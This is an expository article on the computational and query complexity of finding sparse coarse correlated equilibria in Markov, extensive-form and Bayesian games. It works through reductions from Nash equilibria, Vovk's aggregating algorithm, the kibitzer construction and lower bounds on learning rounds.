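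If T and U are polynomial in n, the whole computation takes polynomial time. Combined with Chen and colleagues' hardness result for Nash equilibria whose error shrinks like a power of the number of actions, this gives a corollary. For any constant C > 4, suppose a polynomial-time algorithm could always find

T = nᶜ product Markov policies (with exponent C) whose even mixture is an ε-approximate CCE, where ε = n^(−1/C).

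Then every problem in PPAD would have a polynomial-time algorithm.

The condition C > 4 comes from the limit on T. With ε = n^(−1/C), the quantity ε²√n equals n^(1/2 − 2/C), which grows with n only if C > 4. In that case, its exponential eventually exceeds every polynomial, including the required T.

Raising C makes the algorithm's task easier, because it permits a longer list and a larger error. The corollary therefore covers lists of any polynomial length and errors that shrink as slowly as n^(−0.01). Foster and colleagues extend it to a constant error under a stronger assumption about PPAD. The corollary also resolves the open question about V-learning by showing that the policies from its independent phase cannot always have low regret.

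### Repeating the base game

The reduction starts from a two-player normal-form game, called the base game, with n₀ actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. It builds a Markov game in which the same two players play the base game repeatedly. The horizon H is the largest even number no greater than n₀, and the steps alternate between two types.

| Step | State | Effect of the players' actions |
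|---|---|---|
| Odd | One common state, s | Each player earns its base-game payoff divided by H, and the next state records the joint action |
| Even | One of n₀² recording states | None: both players earn 0 and the game returns to s |

Each round takes two steps, so an episode has H/2 rounds. With 100 actions, the players play the base game 50 times, and the Markov game has 10,001 states.

The recording states are included because a player who deviates might not otherwise know what the opponent had done.

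When the game returns to s, the state no longer records the previous action, so at odd steps a Markov policy on the list can depend only on the step number. It can respond to the recorded action at the even step, but nothing it does there matters. Each policy on the list therefore fixes one pair of mixed strategies for each round, whatever happened in earlier rounds, and the opponent cannot punish a player who deviates. Policies with memory could punish deviations, so Foster and colleagues need a different construction for them.

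The reduction finds a Nash equilibrium of the base game by running the supposed algorithm on the Markov game and searching the list of policies it returns. For each policy and round, it takes the players' pair of mixed strategies and computes what every action would earn against the other player's strategy. It stops at the first pair where neither player can gain much by switching actions. With 1,000 policies and 50 rounds, there are 50,000 pairs to check, and each check takes roughly n₀² multiplications per player, or 10,000 in this example.

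The remaining step is to prove that the search always finds something. The case T = 1 is simple, because each player knows the opponent's timetable in advance. Suppose that in every round at least one player could gain more than 4ε in the base game. Each round has weight 1/H and there are H/2 rounds, so the two players' possible gains over the episode would add up to more than 2ε. One of them could then gain more than ε, and the policy would not be an ε-approximate equilibrium.

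With a longer list, a player who deviates does not know which policy the opponent is following, so the player might have a profitable reply to each policy on the list and still be unable to use any of these replies.

### Two policies and three Heads

Suppose the base game is matching pennies, played for 50 rounds, although the construction would play a two-action game only once. The row player wins 1 if the pennies match, and the column player wins 1 if they differ. The list has two policies. In every round, the column player shows Heads with probability 0.9 under the first policy and 0.1 under the second. The row player tosses a fair coin under both.

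Neither player can gain by deviating if it cannot remember earlier rounds. The row player chooses by a fair coin flip, so the column player wins half the rounds on average whatever it does. The column player, averaged over the two policies, shows Heads half the time in every round, so any row strategy that depends only on the round number wins 25 rounds on average. Yet neither policy contains a pair of strategies close to a Nash equilibrium, because a row player who knew which policy was in use could win 90% of the rounds.

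A row player with memory can work out which policy the opponent is using by watching the opponent's moves. Heads is nine times as likely under the first policy as under the second, so each Heads multiplies the odds in favour of the first policy by nine. The table shows what happens if the opponent uses the first policy and opens with three Heads.

| Heads seen so far | Probability of the first policy | Predicted probability of Heads | Error (true probability is 0.9) |
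|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.820 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.890 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.899 | 0.001 |

The last row follows from 0.9³ = 0.729 and 0.1³ = 0.001, which make the first policy's share of the total 0.729/0.730, or about 99.9%. A Tails would divide the odds by nine, cancelling one Heads, so it would delay the conclusion but rarely change it.

If the row player always shows the side it thinks more likely, it wins about 44.4 of the 50 rounds on average. It would win 45 if it knew the policy from the start, so it loses little more than half a round by having to learn it. If it follows the mixture, it wins only 25, so the mixture is far from a CCE.

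### Vovk's aggregating algorithm

The policies on a real list may be much harder to tell apart, and their mixed strategies may change from round to round. Foster and colleagues give the deviating player a general method, the aggregating algorithm that Vladimir Vovk published in 1990. Let pₕ⁽ᵗ⁾(b) be the probability that policy t assigns to the opponent's action b in round h. In each round, the player does three things:

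1. It gives each policy t a weight proportional to p₁⁽ᵗ⁾(b₁) · p₂⁽ᵗ⁾(b₂) · … · pₕ₋₁⁽ᵗ⁾(bₕ₋₁), where b₁, …, bₕ₋₁ are the opponent's actions so far, and scales the weights to sum to 1.
2. It predicts the opponent's next action with qₕ, the weighted average of the distributions pₕ⁽ᵗ⁾.
3. It plays a best reply to qₕ.

In Vovk's setting, a forecaster combines the advice of several experts, and after each round every expert incurs a loss that depends on its forecast. Here the experts are the T policies, and a policy that gave probability p to the action that occurred incurs a loss of log(1/p). For this loss, Vovk's algorithm reduces to a Bayesian mixture (*Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating*, 2014). The weights are then the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives to the policies when all of them start out equally likely, as in the table above.

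The algorithm's total log loss exceeds that of the policy in use by at most log T, regardless of the number of rounds. This is because the product of the probabilities that the algorithm's successive predictions gave to the actions that occurred equals the average, over the T policies, of the probability each policy gave to the whole sequence. That average is at least 1/T of the probability given by the policy in use, and taking negative logarithms gives the bound.

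The algorithm assigned the three Heads probability (0.729 + 0.001)/2 = 0.365, for a log loss of 1.008. The first policy assigned them probability 0.729, for a log loss of 0.316. The difference is 0.692, just under log 2 ≈ 0.693, and it can never exceed log 2, however many rounds are played.

The charges also limit how wrong the predictions can be. Let δₕ be the total variation distance between the prediction qₕ and the opponent's true distribution in round h, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any set of actions. When the true policy generates the actions, the expected extra charge in a round is the relative entropy between the two distributions, and Pinsker's inequality says that this is at least δₕ². Over R rounds, therefore,

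E[ δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_R² ] ≤ log T.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error then satisfies

E[ (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_R)/R ] ≤ √(log T / R).

For a list of a million policies and 2,500 rounds, the average error is at most about 0.074. For a trillion policies, the bound rises only to about 0.105, because squaring the length of the list doubles log T.

The player may never find out which policy is in use. Identical policies on the list can't be told apart, and policies that differ only after round 40 can't be told apart during the first 40 rounds. This does no harm, because when two policies prescribe the same behaviour in a round, the player should reply to both in the same way. When they prescribe different behaviour, the player may predict badly for a few rounds, but the total prediction error is at most log T.

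### From predictions to a Nash equilibrium

A player that predicts its opponent's action accurately can choose a nearly optimal reply. Payoffs in the base game lie between 0 and 1, so an error of δ in the prediction shifts the expected payoff of any action by at most δ. The player might overrate the action it chooses by up to δ and underrate the best action by up to δ, so it loses at most 2δ compared with the best reply to the opponent's true distribution.

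Now take any pair of mixed strategies on the list, and ask how much player j could gain in the base game by switching to a best reply. Let gⱼ be the average of this gain over all policies and rounds. A player who uses the aggregating algorithm gains at least gⱼ − 2√(log T / R) per round, on average. Only half the steps carry rewards, so its gain over the episode is at least half of that. In an ε-approximate CCE, the gain over the episode cannot exceed ε, and so

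gⱼ ≤ 2ε + 2√(log T / R) for each of the two players.

Adding the two inequalities gives

g₁ + g₂ ≤ 4ε + 4√(log T / R).

The left side is an average over all the pairs on the list, so at least one pair has gains that add up to no more than the right side. Neither gain is negative, so this pair is a Nash equilibrium of the base game to that accuracy. The search will find this pair or another equally good one.

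The last term comes from not knowing the policy. To keep it comparable to ε, log T must be small compared with ε²R, and therefore with ε²n₀, since R is about n₀/2. The Markov game needs n₀² recording states, so n₀ is about √n/2 in the theorem, which requires log T to be below ε²√n/32. Under this condition, the last term is at most about 1.4ε.

The total is then about 5.4ε, not the 4ε in the theorem. The published proof gets 4ε because it mistakenly compares the sum of the two players' gains with the limit for a single player. The corollary still holds as stated, because a constant factor in the error does not affect the hardness result of Chen and colleagues.

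The aggregating algorithm appears only in the proof. The reduction builds the game, calls the supposed algorithm once and checks the pairs, without running any inference.

### Long lists escape the argument

The limit on T reflects a change in the problem when the list of policies is very long. In the 50-round matching pennies example, the list could instead contain one policy for each of the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible sequences of Heads and Tails. In each policy, the column player follows the sequence and the row player tosses a fair coin every round. The column player's past actions then reveal nothing about its next one, because for every sequence that continues with Heads after the same past actions, another continues with Tails.

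This mixture is an exact CCE, even against players with perfect memory. Yet every pair on the list is far from a Nash equilibrium, because a row player who knows that the next action is Heads can win for certain instead of half the time. Here log T is about 35, comparable to the number of rounds, so the guarantee on the predictions is too weak to be useful.

The CCE that backward induction finds has the same structure. In repeated Chicken, a traffic light could choose one of the three safe outcomes independently in each of the 50 rounds. A table of 50 distributions, one for each round, describes this equilibrium, but writing it as an even mixture of product policies takes one policy for each of the 3⁵⁰ (about 7 × 10²³) possible sequences of outcomes. The theorem does not conflict with backward induction, because a short table of correlated distributions can represent a mixture of an enormous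 number of product policies.

Even a much more demanding equilibrium is tractable when the list may be long. In *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) study a mediator who shows each player its complete recommended policy before play begins, including what to do at states the game may never reach. A player can use the whole recommendation to choose any history-dependent deviation. They give an algorithm that finds an ε-approximate equilibrium of this kind in time S·(AH/ε)^(cn) times a polynomial in the input's length in bits, where S is the number of states, A the largest number of actions, H the horizon, n the number of players and c a constant. For two players, this is polynomial time.

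Their algorithm draws the recommendations at different states independently, so the resulting mixture can contain exponentially many policies. The strength of the permitted deviations therefore cannot explain the hardness of SparseMarkovCCE by itself, and the hardness also depends on the requirement that the mixture be short.

Independent learners can also reach a sparse CCE, given enough time. Yorulmaz and colleagues give a learning rule for games with a finite horizon H. After T episodes, every player's average regret, measured against history-dependent deviations, shrinks like T^(−3/(3H+1)). The rule requires, after each episode, the value every action would have had at every state. With ten steps, the exponent is −3/31, so halving the regret takes about 1,300 times as many episodes. The list of policies the learners produce is a valid solution, but its length grows exponentially with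 the horizon.

### Why Hedge succeeds in a one-shot game

Hedge does not conflict with the theorem either, because a deviating player in a normal-form game chooses its action before it sees the opponent move, and the game then ends, so it has no chance to learn from the opponent's play. It faces the average of the opponent's mixed strategies, and low regret ensures that no action does much better against this average than the player already does.

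Suppose we turn each of the 3,400 pairs that Hedge produced into a policy for the repeated game that plays that pair in every round. In each round, the opponent's strategy, averaged over the pairs, is the same as before, so a player without memory still cannot gain much. But the opponent now uses the same mixed strategy throughout the episode, so a player with memory can learn to predict it. If the pairs are far from Nash equilibria and there are enough rounds, at least one player can profit from doing so.

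Running Hedge separately for each round and joining the results would not repair the list. In episode t, the players would use the t-th pair from each run. If the runs were identical, the policies would be the same as before. Even if they were independent, a player could still infer t from the opponent's behaviour in one round, because the list has only 3,400 entries and each entry fixes the behaviour in all rounds. Preventing this would require combining each pair for the first round with each pair for the second, and so on, which would increase the list's length to 3,400 raised to the number of rounds.

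### How large the game has to be

The theorem holds for every n, but it implies little about games of moderate size. The table gives the limit on T for an error of ε = 0.05.

| Size of the Markov game, n | Actions in the base game | Rounds | Limit on T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 5,000 | 2,500 | about 2 |
| 10¹⁰ | 50,000 | 25,000 | about 2,500 |
| 10¹² | 500,000 | 250,000 | about 8 × 10³³ |

The theorem covers only lists of one or two policies with a hundred million states, but every list a computer could ever write down with a trillion. A list of one policy is a Nash equilibrium. The change is abrupt because the limit on list length is exponential in √n, and the exponent is less than 1 until ε²√n passes 32.

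Even the last row does not give PPAD-hardness for a fixed error of 0.05, because it leads to a Nash problem with constant accuracy, and the standard assumption is not enough to show that this problem is hard. In the corollary, ε shrinks as the game grows, so the result takes effect only in even larger games. For C = 8, the theorem's condition first holds when n is about 10¹⁶, where ε is 0.01 and the list may have up to 10¹²⁸ entries.

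These figures give the range of games that one proof covers, and smaller games may also be hard. The corollary is about how running time grows with the size of the game, so it does not rule out an algorithm that works well on every game small enough to store.

### The same limit in discounted games

Yorulmaz and colleagues extended the result to games with a discount factor γ. Their construction plays a finite game of H steps and then moves to a state where nothing more happens. Because discounting gives later steps less weight, an ε-approximate CCE of the discounted game guarantees only that the error in the finite game is at most ε/γᴴ⁻¹. With γ = 0.9 and 100 steps, this bound is about 34,000 times ε.

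This factor stays polynomial in the size of the game only if the number of steps grows no faster than the logarithm of that size. The inference step needs about (log T)/ε² rounds, where ε is now the accuracy in the base game. If T is polynomial, a logarithmic number of rounds is enough only when ε is constant. Yorulmaz and colleagues therefore have to assume that End-of-a-Line takes exponential time, a stronger assumption than that it has no polynomial-time algorithm. Under their assumption, for every fixed rational discount factor between 0 and 1 and every polynomial limit on T, there is a constant c > 0 such that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a sparse CCE with error n⁻ᶜ.

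## History-dependent policies and unknown games

The hardness result for short lists covers only Markov policies. Agents with memory can also react to what the other players did earlier in the episode. Foster and colleagues' second theorem extends the result to such agents, but it needs a third player and a slightly stronger assumption. Their third theorem makes no assumption about computation, but it applies to many-player games that the algorithm does not know in advance.

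### How punishment defeats the first proof

In the first reduction, a player who deviated could learn to predict its opponent, and the opponent carried on as before. An opponent with memory can notice the deviation and retaliate.

Suppose two drivers play Chicken for 50 rounds and see each other's moves. Each driver's policy is to swerve until the other goes straight, and then go straight in every later round. If both follow it, each earns 6 per round, or 300 in total. A driver who deviates by going straight earns 7 in that round, but then faces an opponent who always goes straight, and can earn at most 2 in each later round. A driver therefore gains by deviating only in the last round, which raises the total from 300 to 301. This is an average gain of 0.02 per round, so these policies are an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

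Yet both drivers swerve in every round. This is far from an equilibrium of a single game of Chicken, because either driver could gain a full point by going straight. If the reduction searched the 50 rounds for a near-equilibrium, it would find none. A driver that deviates can still predict its opponent's moves perfectly, but after the deviation those moves are all punishment.

The general principle is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In Chicken this value is 2. According to the folk theorem, if the players can jointly achieve some average payoffs that give each player at least its minimax value, then some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game has those payoffs. The players follow a fixed schedule that produces them, and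 if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to its minimax value from then on.

Repeated games have many more equilibria than one-shot games, and some might be easier to find. A list of history-dependent policies could in principle be a sparse coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) without revealing any Nash equilibrium of the base game.

### The kibitzer

In *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) make punishment useless by adding a player called the kibitzer, from a Yiddish word for an onlooker who gives advice. In each round, while the original players choose their actions, the kibitzer names one of them and suggests an action. The kibitzer earns whatever that player would have gained in the base game by taking the suggested action instead of the one it chose, and the named player pays this amount. If the suggested action would have left the player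 worse off, the kibitzer pays the player the difference. Everyone else earns 0.

The original payoffs no longer go to anyone directly, and only set the size of these transfers. With Chicken as the base game, the kibitzer has four possible suggestions, and it earns the following amounts:

| Row driver, column driver | Row: swerve | Row: straight | Column: swerve | Column: straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
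| Swerve, swerve | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Swerve, straight | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Straight, swerve | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Straight, straight | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If both drivers always swerve, the kibitzer earns 1 per round by telling either of them to go straight. If each driver chooses by tossing a separate fair coin, all four outcomes are equally likely, and telling the row driver to swerve earns (0 + 0 − 1 + 2)/4 = 0.25 on average. If each driver swerves with probability 2/3, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, every suggestion earns 0 on average. In general, when the players randomise independently, the kibitzer's best suggestion earns the largest average gain any player could make by switching actions. This is the smallest ε for which the players' strategies are an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium.

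The drivers cannot push the kibitzer's average payoff below 0, because it can always name the row driver and draw its suggestion from the same probabilities that driver is using. The suggested action then does as well on average as the driver's own, so the kibitzer earns 0. The drivers can hold it to 0 only by playing a Nash equilibrium of Chicken, so punishing it as harshly as possible produces an equilibrium, which is what the reduction is designed to find.

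Each driver can also avoid losing by playing a best reply in Chicken to the other driver's strategy, since no suggestion would then improve on its action. In an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, each driver's average reward is therefore at least −ε. The three players' rewards always sum to zero, so the kibitzer earns at most 2ε on average, and could earn at most 3ε by deviating. Making the best suggestion in every round would earn it at least 0 each time, whatever the drivers do in response. Since its average would still be at most 3ε, the drivers' strategies must be close to a Nash equilibrium of Chicken in most of the rounds that follow.

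The argument fails if the drivers can coordinate. Suppose a shared coin decides in each round which driver swerves and which goes straight. The two middle rows of the table are then equally likely, and even the best suggestion loses half a point on average. Under any one product policy on the list, the drivers randomise independently in each round, given what has happened so far. The kibitzer therefore faces such coordination only until it has worked out which policy is in use.

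Borgs and colleagues used the kibitzer to prove that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated three-player game is PPAD-hard under randomised reductions, even if all payoffs are −1, 0 or 1. They also concluded that, under the same assumption as in the next theorem, no efficient program for learning to play repeated games with three or more players is always a best reply to itself. For any such program, there are games in which a player whose opponents all run it would do better with a different one.

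### The theorem for three players

SparseCCE is Foster and colleagues' version of SparseMarkovCCE in which the T product policies may depend on history. A circuit of size at most N must compute each player's action probabilities at each step.

Suppose that 1 < T < exp(ε²n/16), and that some algorithm solves this problem in time U for every three-player Markov game of size at most n. Then, by the theorem, a randomised algorithm can find a 50ε-approximate Nash equilibrium of any two-player normal-form game with n/2 actions per player. It fails with probability at most δ, for any chosen δ > 0, and its running time is at most a fixed power of nTNU·log(1/δ)/ε.

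As before, the hardness of computing Nash equilibria gives a corollary. Suppose that, for some constant C > 4, a polynomial-time algorithm could always find n^C product policies, given by circuits of size at most n^C, whose even mixture has error n^(−1/C). Then every problem in PPAD would be in RP, here the class of search problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm solves with probability at least 2/3, reporting failure otherwise. Researchers consider this about as unlikely as a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD.

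The exponent in the limit on T now grows with n instead of √n, because the game no longer needs thousands of states to record the players' actions. Foster and colleagues hide the record in the last digits of the rewards. For example, a reward of 0.25 might become 0.25000000021307, where the last six digits identify actions 2, 13 and 7. The added amount is too small to affect the equilibrium noticeably, but every player can read the others' moves from its own reward. The Markov game therefore has only one state, so the three players repeat the same game at every step.

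Because of the constant 50, the theorem is weak unless ε is small. At ε = 0.01, it yields a Nash equilibrium with an error of up to 0.5 in a game whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For the same ε, it covers lists of up to about 500 policies when n is a million, and up to about 10²⁷ when n is ten million.

The circuits must compute the probabilities from the observed history alone. An agent that draws a secret random key during the episode and uses it later may have no such small circuit. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) uses such secrets in infinitely repeated games. If a player deviates, the others use their actions to send one another an encrypted random seed, which they then use to coordinate their punishment, much as the drivers did with the shared coin. This gives an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time, but only against players who lack the computing power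 to break the encryption. A sparse CCE must withstand every deviation, however much computation it takes.

### Why the reduction has to simulate an episode

In the Markov case, the reduction could check every pair of mixed strategies on the list without running the inference algorithm. But a history-dependent policy can prescribe a different pair after every history. If the two original players have 100 actions each and the kibitzer has 200 suggestions, each step has 2 million possible joint actions, and there are more than 10³¹ possible histories after five steps.

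Checking only the histories that occur when everyone follows the policies would not help either. Suppose both drivers swerve in all 50 rounds while the kibitzer keeps telling the row driver to swerve, so everyone earns 0. If anyone deviates, the drivers switch to the mixed Nash equilibrium, after which nobody can earn more than 0. Deviating therefore gains at most one point, an average of 0.02 per round, so these policies are an approximate equilibrium. But the drivers play a Nash equilibrium of Chicken only after someone has deviated.

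The reduction therefore simulates an episode in which the kibitzer deviates:

1. It picks one of the T policies at random, and the original players follow it. The simulated kibitzer does not know which policy this is.
2. At each step, Vovk's aggregating algorithm predicts each player's next action from the history so far.
3. The reduction draws many joint actions from these predictions and uses them to estimate what each suggestion would earn.
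4. If even the best suggestion would earn less than a set threshold, the reduction stops and returns the predicted strategies as the Nash equilibrium.
5. Otherwise, the kibitzer makes the best suggestion, the players act, and the simulation moves to the next step.

The kibitzer's average reward in this simulation must be small for the same reason as with a single equilibrium, though the bound now includes a term for prediction errors that grows only with log T. If the best suggestion looked valuable at every step, the kibitzer's average reward would exceed this bound, so at some step no suggestion looks valuable. Foster and colleagues show that a single simulation finds a suitable equilibrium with probability at least 1/3, so at least one of twelve independent simulations succeeds with probability above 99%.

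The choice of policy and the players' actions are random, which is why the corollary refers to RP.

Borgs and colleagues also recover the equilibrium by simulation, but they start from a single strategy for each player, so their kibitzer knows what the others will do and doesn't have to infer it.

### Two players

Foster and colleagues leave open whether SparseCCE is hard for two-player Markov games. The kibitzer reduction can't be used to show this because it adds a player. A two-player version would have to start from a one-player game, where finding an equilibrium only requires picking the best action.

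An algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time in infinitely repeated two-player games where players care about their average payoff. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) gives one based on the folk theorem. It computes each player's minimax value by solving a zero-sum game with linear programming. It then looks for a schedule of joint actions that gives both players more than these values, and uses the zero-sum strategies as threats to enforce it. In Chicken, each driver's minimax value is 2, and both can agree to swerve and earn 6 each.

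Munoz de Cote and Littman, in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, extend the method to two players who play a whole Markov game repeatedly. Their algorithm searches for the agreement that maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over their minimax values. Maximising a weighted sum of the players' rewards as a team is an ordinary Markov decision process, which is easy to solve. The algorithm adjusts the weights in a kind of binary search, and each step at least halves the area in which the best agreement can lie. If no agreement benefits both players, each plays the strategy that guarantees its own minimax value.

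This algorithm does not solve SparseCCE for two players, because it punishes a deviation in later rounds of a game that repeats forever. In SparseCCE, the punishment has to happen within the rest of the episode. If a deviation leads to a state where the other player cannot lower the deviator's reward, the threat of punishment does not deter it. Two-player Markov games might therefore be hard even though repeated games are easy.

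Foster and colleagues point out that Littman and Stone's result can be extended to a finite number of rounds, so a hardness proof for two players would need a game whose states do more than record the last moves. Whether the two-player case is hard appears to be still open in late 2026. Farina and colleagues published a hardness result in July 2026 that also holds for two players, but it concerns stationary policies, which cannot carry out threats that depend on history.

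With three players, even finding the harshest punishment is hard. Borgs and colleagues prove that approximating a player's minimax value is NP-hard, by a reduction from the problem of colouring the n nodes of a graph with three colours so that linked nodes always differ. Two players each name a node and a colour. The third wins if they gave one node two colours or two linked nodes the same colour, or if it correctly guesses which node one of them named. If the graph has a valid colouring, the first two players can pick nodes at random and name their colours in that colouring, which limits the third player's chance of winning to 1/n. Otherwise, the third player can always win with probability at least 1/n + 1/(3n²).

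*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) gives this result as the reason Littman and Stone's technique does not extend to more players. But the difficulty of finding threats cannot explain why the kibitzer game is hard, since every player's minimax value in that game is 0. The players have no payoffs above those values to agree on, so the folk theorem gives no equilibrium that is easier to find.

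The hardness depends on players moving at the same time. *On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games* (2010) gives an algorithm for repeated games in which players take turns. The algorithm finds an ε-approximate equilibrium for any number of players, in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε.

### Unknown games with many players

All the results so far apply even when the algorithm knows the whole game. An algorithm that does not know the whole game can also be limited by how much information it must collect, however fast it computes.

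Foster and colleagues measure this information in queries. In each query, the algorithm chooses any step, state and joint action, and receives every player's reward and the exact probabilities of the next state. A learner that plays the game gets less information, because it must reach a state before it can try an action there, and it then sees only one randomly drawn next state. Learning by playing therefore takes at least as many steps as the number of queries needed in the easier setting.

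The paper's third theorem concerns games with m + 1 players and size at most 2m⁶. For some constants c, ε > 0, suppose an algorithm always finds a list of T product policies, with 1 < T < exp(cm), whose even mixture is an ε/(10m)-approximate CCE. Then it must make at least 2^Ω(m) queries, which is exponential in m. This bound holds however complicated the policies are, even if one computer controls all the players and has unlimited computing time. It would also hold if every problem in PPAD had a fast algorithm.

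The bound comes from Aviad Rubinstein's 2016 result about normal-form games. He proved that, for some constant accuracy, any randomised algorithm that finds an approximate Nash equilibrium with probability at least 2/3 needs 2^Ω(m) queries in m-player games with two actions per player. Each query reveals all players' payoffs for one joint action.

The kibitzer construction extends this bound to Markov games. To answer a query about the kibitzer game, the reduction needs at most two payoff queries in the base game, one for the players' actual joint action and one with the suggested change. The simulated episode adds only polynomially many more. So if an algorithm could find a short list with few queries, the reduction could find a Nash equilibrium with few queries, which Rubinstein's theorem rules out. Episodes in these games last at least m⁵ steps, long enough for the kibitzer to learn to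 predict all m players accurately.

Checking a proposed equilibrium takes far fewer queries than finding one, because random samples are enough to estimate how much each player could gain by deviating. With 60 players and two actions each, the sampling formula that Foster and colleagues use requires about 376,000 joint actions for an error of 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure. The full game has more than 10¹⁸ joint actions.

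A bound of this kind requires many players, because with a fixed number the algorithm can query the entire table and then take as long as it needs to compute a Nash equilibrium. Any hardness result for three players must therefore rely on a computational assumption.

For learners, each step of an episode counts as one query. If episodes have polynomially many steps, the players need a number of episodes exponential in m before every player's average regret falls well below 1/m.

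In normal-form games, the number of players does not slow learning in this way. A player with n actions who sees only its own payoffs can keep its regret over T rounds to about √(Tn), ignoring logarithmic factors. With two actions, reaching an average regret of 0.01 takes roughly 20,000 rounds, whether there are 3 players or 60. These learners do not have to find a Nash equilibrium. In the repeated kibitzer game, however, a player with memory can exploit any short list that does not lead to one.

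The bound does not apply to longer lists or to policies that use shared randomness. V-learning, for example, returns a correlated policy. Garrido-Merchán notes that the number of samples it needs depends on the largest action set of any single player, not on the number of joint actions.

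## Lower bounds on the number of learning rounds in other games

Independent learners produce one product strategy per round, so if they reach low regret in T rounds, their strategies form a T-sparse CCE. If no polynomial-time algorithm can find a T-sparse CCE in some kind of game, efficient learners therefore need more than T rounds to reach low regret, even under central control. This rules out every polynomial number of rounds in Markov games and gives a specific minimum in other kinds of game.

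The bound doesn't depend on how the players learn. They may use different algorithms, remember every past round, or take turns updating, so that the last player has already seen the others' new strategies. But the method gives no bound for two-player zero-sum games, because a list of length one is easy to find in those games.

### Repeating a game inside a tree

An extensive-form game is a tree whose branching points, or nodes, each belong to a player or to chance. Play starts at the root and ends at a leaf, where every player receives a payoff. Players often cannot tell some of their nodes apart. In poker, for example, a player cannot distinguish nodes that differ only in the opponent's cards. Nodes that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player must behave the same way at all of them. One round of learning is one play of the whole game.

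In *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria*, Anagnostides and colleagues adapted the kibitzer reduction to these games. In their game tree, two players and the kibitzer play a normal-form game with m actions H times in a row. The reduction requires the kibitzer because strategies on a tree can include threats. The tree simplifies other steps. Each node identifies the moves that led to it, so the rewards need not encode them, and the reduction can check every node instead of simulating random episodes. If H is at least (log T)/ε², one of the nodes gives a 9ε-approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game.

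The drawback is that the tree grows by a factor of 2m³ with each repetition. With 10 actions, a list of 100 strategies and ε = 0.1, the players must repeat the game 461 times, and the tree has about 10¹⁵²² nodes. The corresponding Markov game has one state and 2,000 joint actions, no matter how many times the players repeat the game.

The reduction is therefore useful only when H is small, which requires a constant ε. At constant accuracy, an algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium in about m^(log m) steps, so PPAD-hardness alone is not enough. Anagnostides and colleagues instead assume the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, under which End-of-a-Line takes time exponential in the length of its strings, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This assumption implies that roughly m^(log m) steps are also necessary.

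Let L be the base-2 logarithm of the number of nodes. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that, for some constant ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an ε-approximate CCE that is an even mixture of

2^(L^(1/2 − o(1)))

product strategies, where o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to zero as the tree grows. Efficient learners therefore need at least that many rounds to bring every player's average regret below ε. The result holds for three players, and the paper leaves the two-player case open.

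The square root comes from the size of the tree. The reduction takes about m^H steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent, so it contradicts the assumption only if H is smaller than log m. When H is close to log m, L is about (log m)². The reduction works for lists with log T up to ε²H, which is then about log m, or √L.

### A stronger bound from private information

In a Bayesian game, the players' types are drawn at random from a known joint distribution. Each player learns its own type, and then all players act once. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, a bidder's type is how much they value the item. A strategy specifies what to do for each type.

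Peng and Rubinstein (2024), in *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games*, improved the bound by repeating a Bayesian game inside the tree. Rubinstein had already shown that finding a Nash equilibrium of a Bayesian game is PPAD-complete at some constant accuracy, even with two players and two actions. That result requires the equilibrium to be accurate for every type, and an average over types can hide large errors. If a player with 1,000 equally likely types loses 0.5 by playing badly with one of them, its average loss is 0.0005. Peng and Rubinstein therefore let the kibitzer choose the player's type as well as suggest an action. Chance then draws the other player's type, which the kibitzer does not see. The kibitzer earns the full 0.5 by choosing the badly played type.

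Their theorem raises the bound to 2^(L^(1 − o(1))), where L is now the base-2 logarithm of the number of information sets. It also relies on a weaker assumption, that PPAD-complete problems can't be solved in quasi-polynomial time, meaning time n^((log n)^c) for input size n and some constant c.

The exponent improves because the tree can repeat the game more often. If the Bayesian game has n types, it can be repeated (log n)ᵏ times for any fixed k, and the reduction still takes only quasi-polynomial time. L is then about (log n)ᵏ⁺¹, while log T can be about (log n)ᵏ. Setting k = 1 gives the square root again, and k = 9 gives L^0.9.

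### How many rounds are enough

Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, can treat each complete strategy for a tree as one action. A player with 1,000 information sets and two actions at each has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, but regret depends on this number only through its logarithm, about 693. Ignoring constant factors, about 69,000 rounds are enough to bring average regret down to 0.1. Gabriele Farina and three co-authors showed in 2022 how to compute each update in time polynomial in the size of the tree, without listing the strategies.

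Efficient independent learning is therefore possible on trees but not in general Markov games. A Markov game with a short description can have exponentially many histories, and a deviating player may respond differently to each. In a tree, each history has its own node in the description, so a polynomial-time algorithm can process them all.

The table compares the bounds at constant accuracy, leaving out constant factors and the number of actions at each information set.

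| Game and learners | Rounds needed | Assumption | Rounds that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive-form, any efficient learners (Anagnostides and colleagues) | 2^(L^(1/2 − o(1))) | Exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD | 2^L |
| Extensive-form, any efficient learners (Peng and Rubinstein) | 2^(L^(1 − o(1))) | No quasi-polynomial algorithm for PPAD | 2^L |
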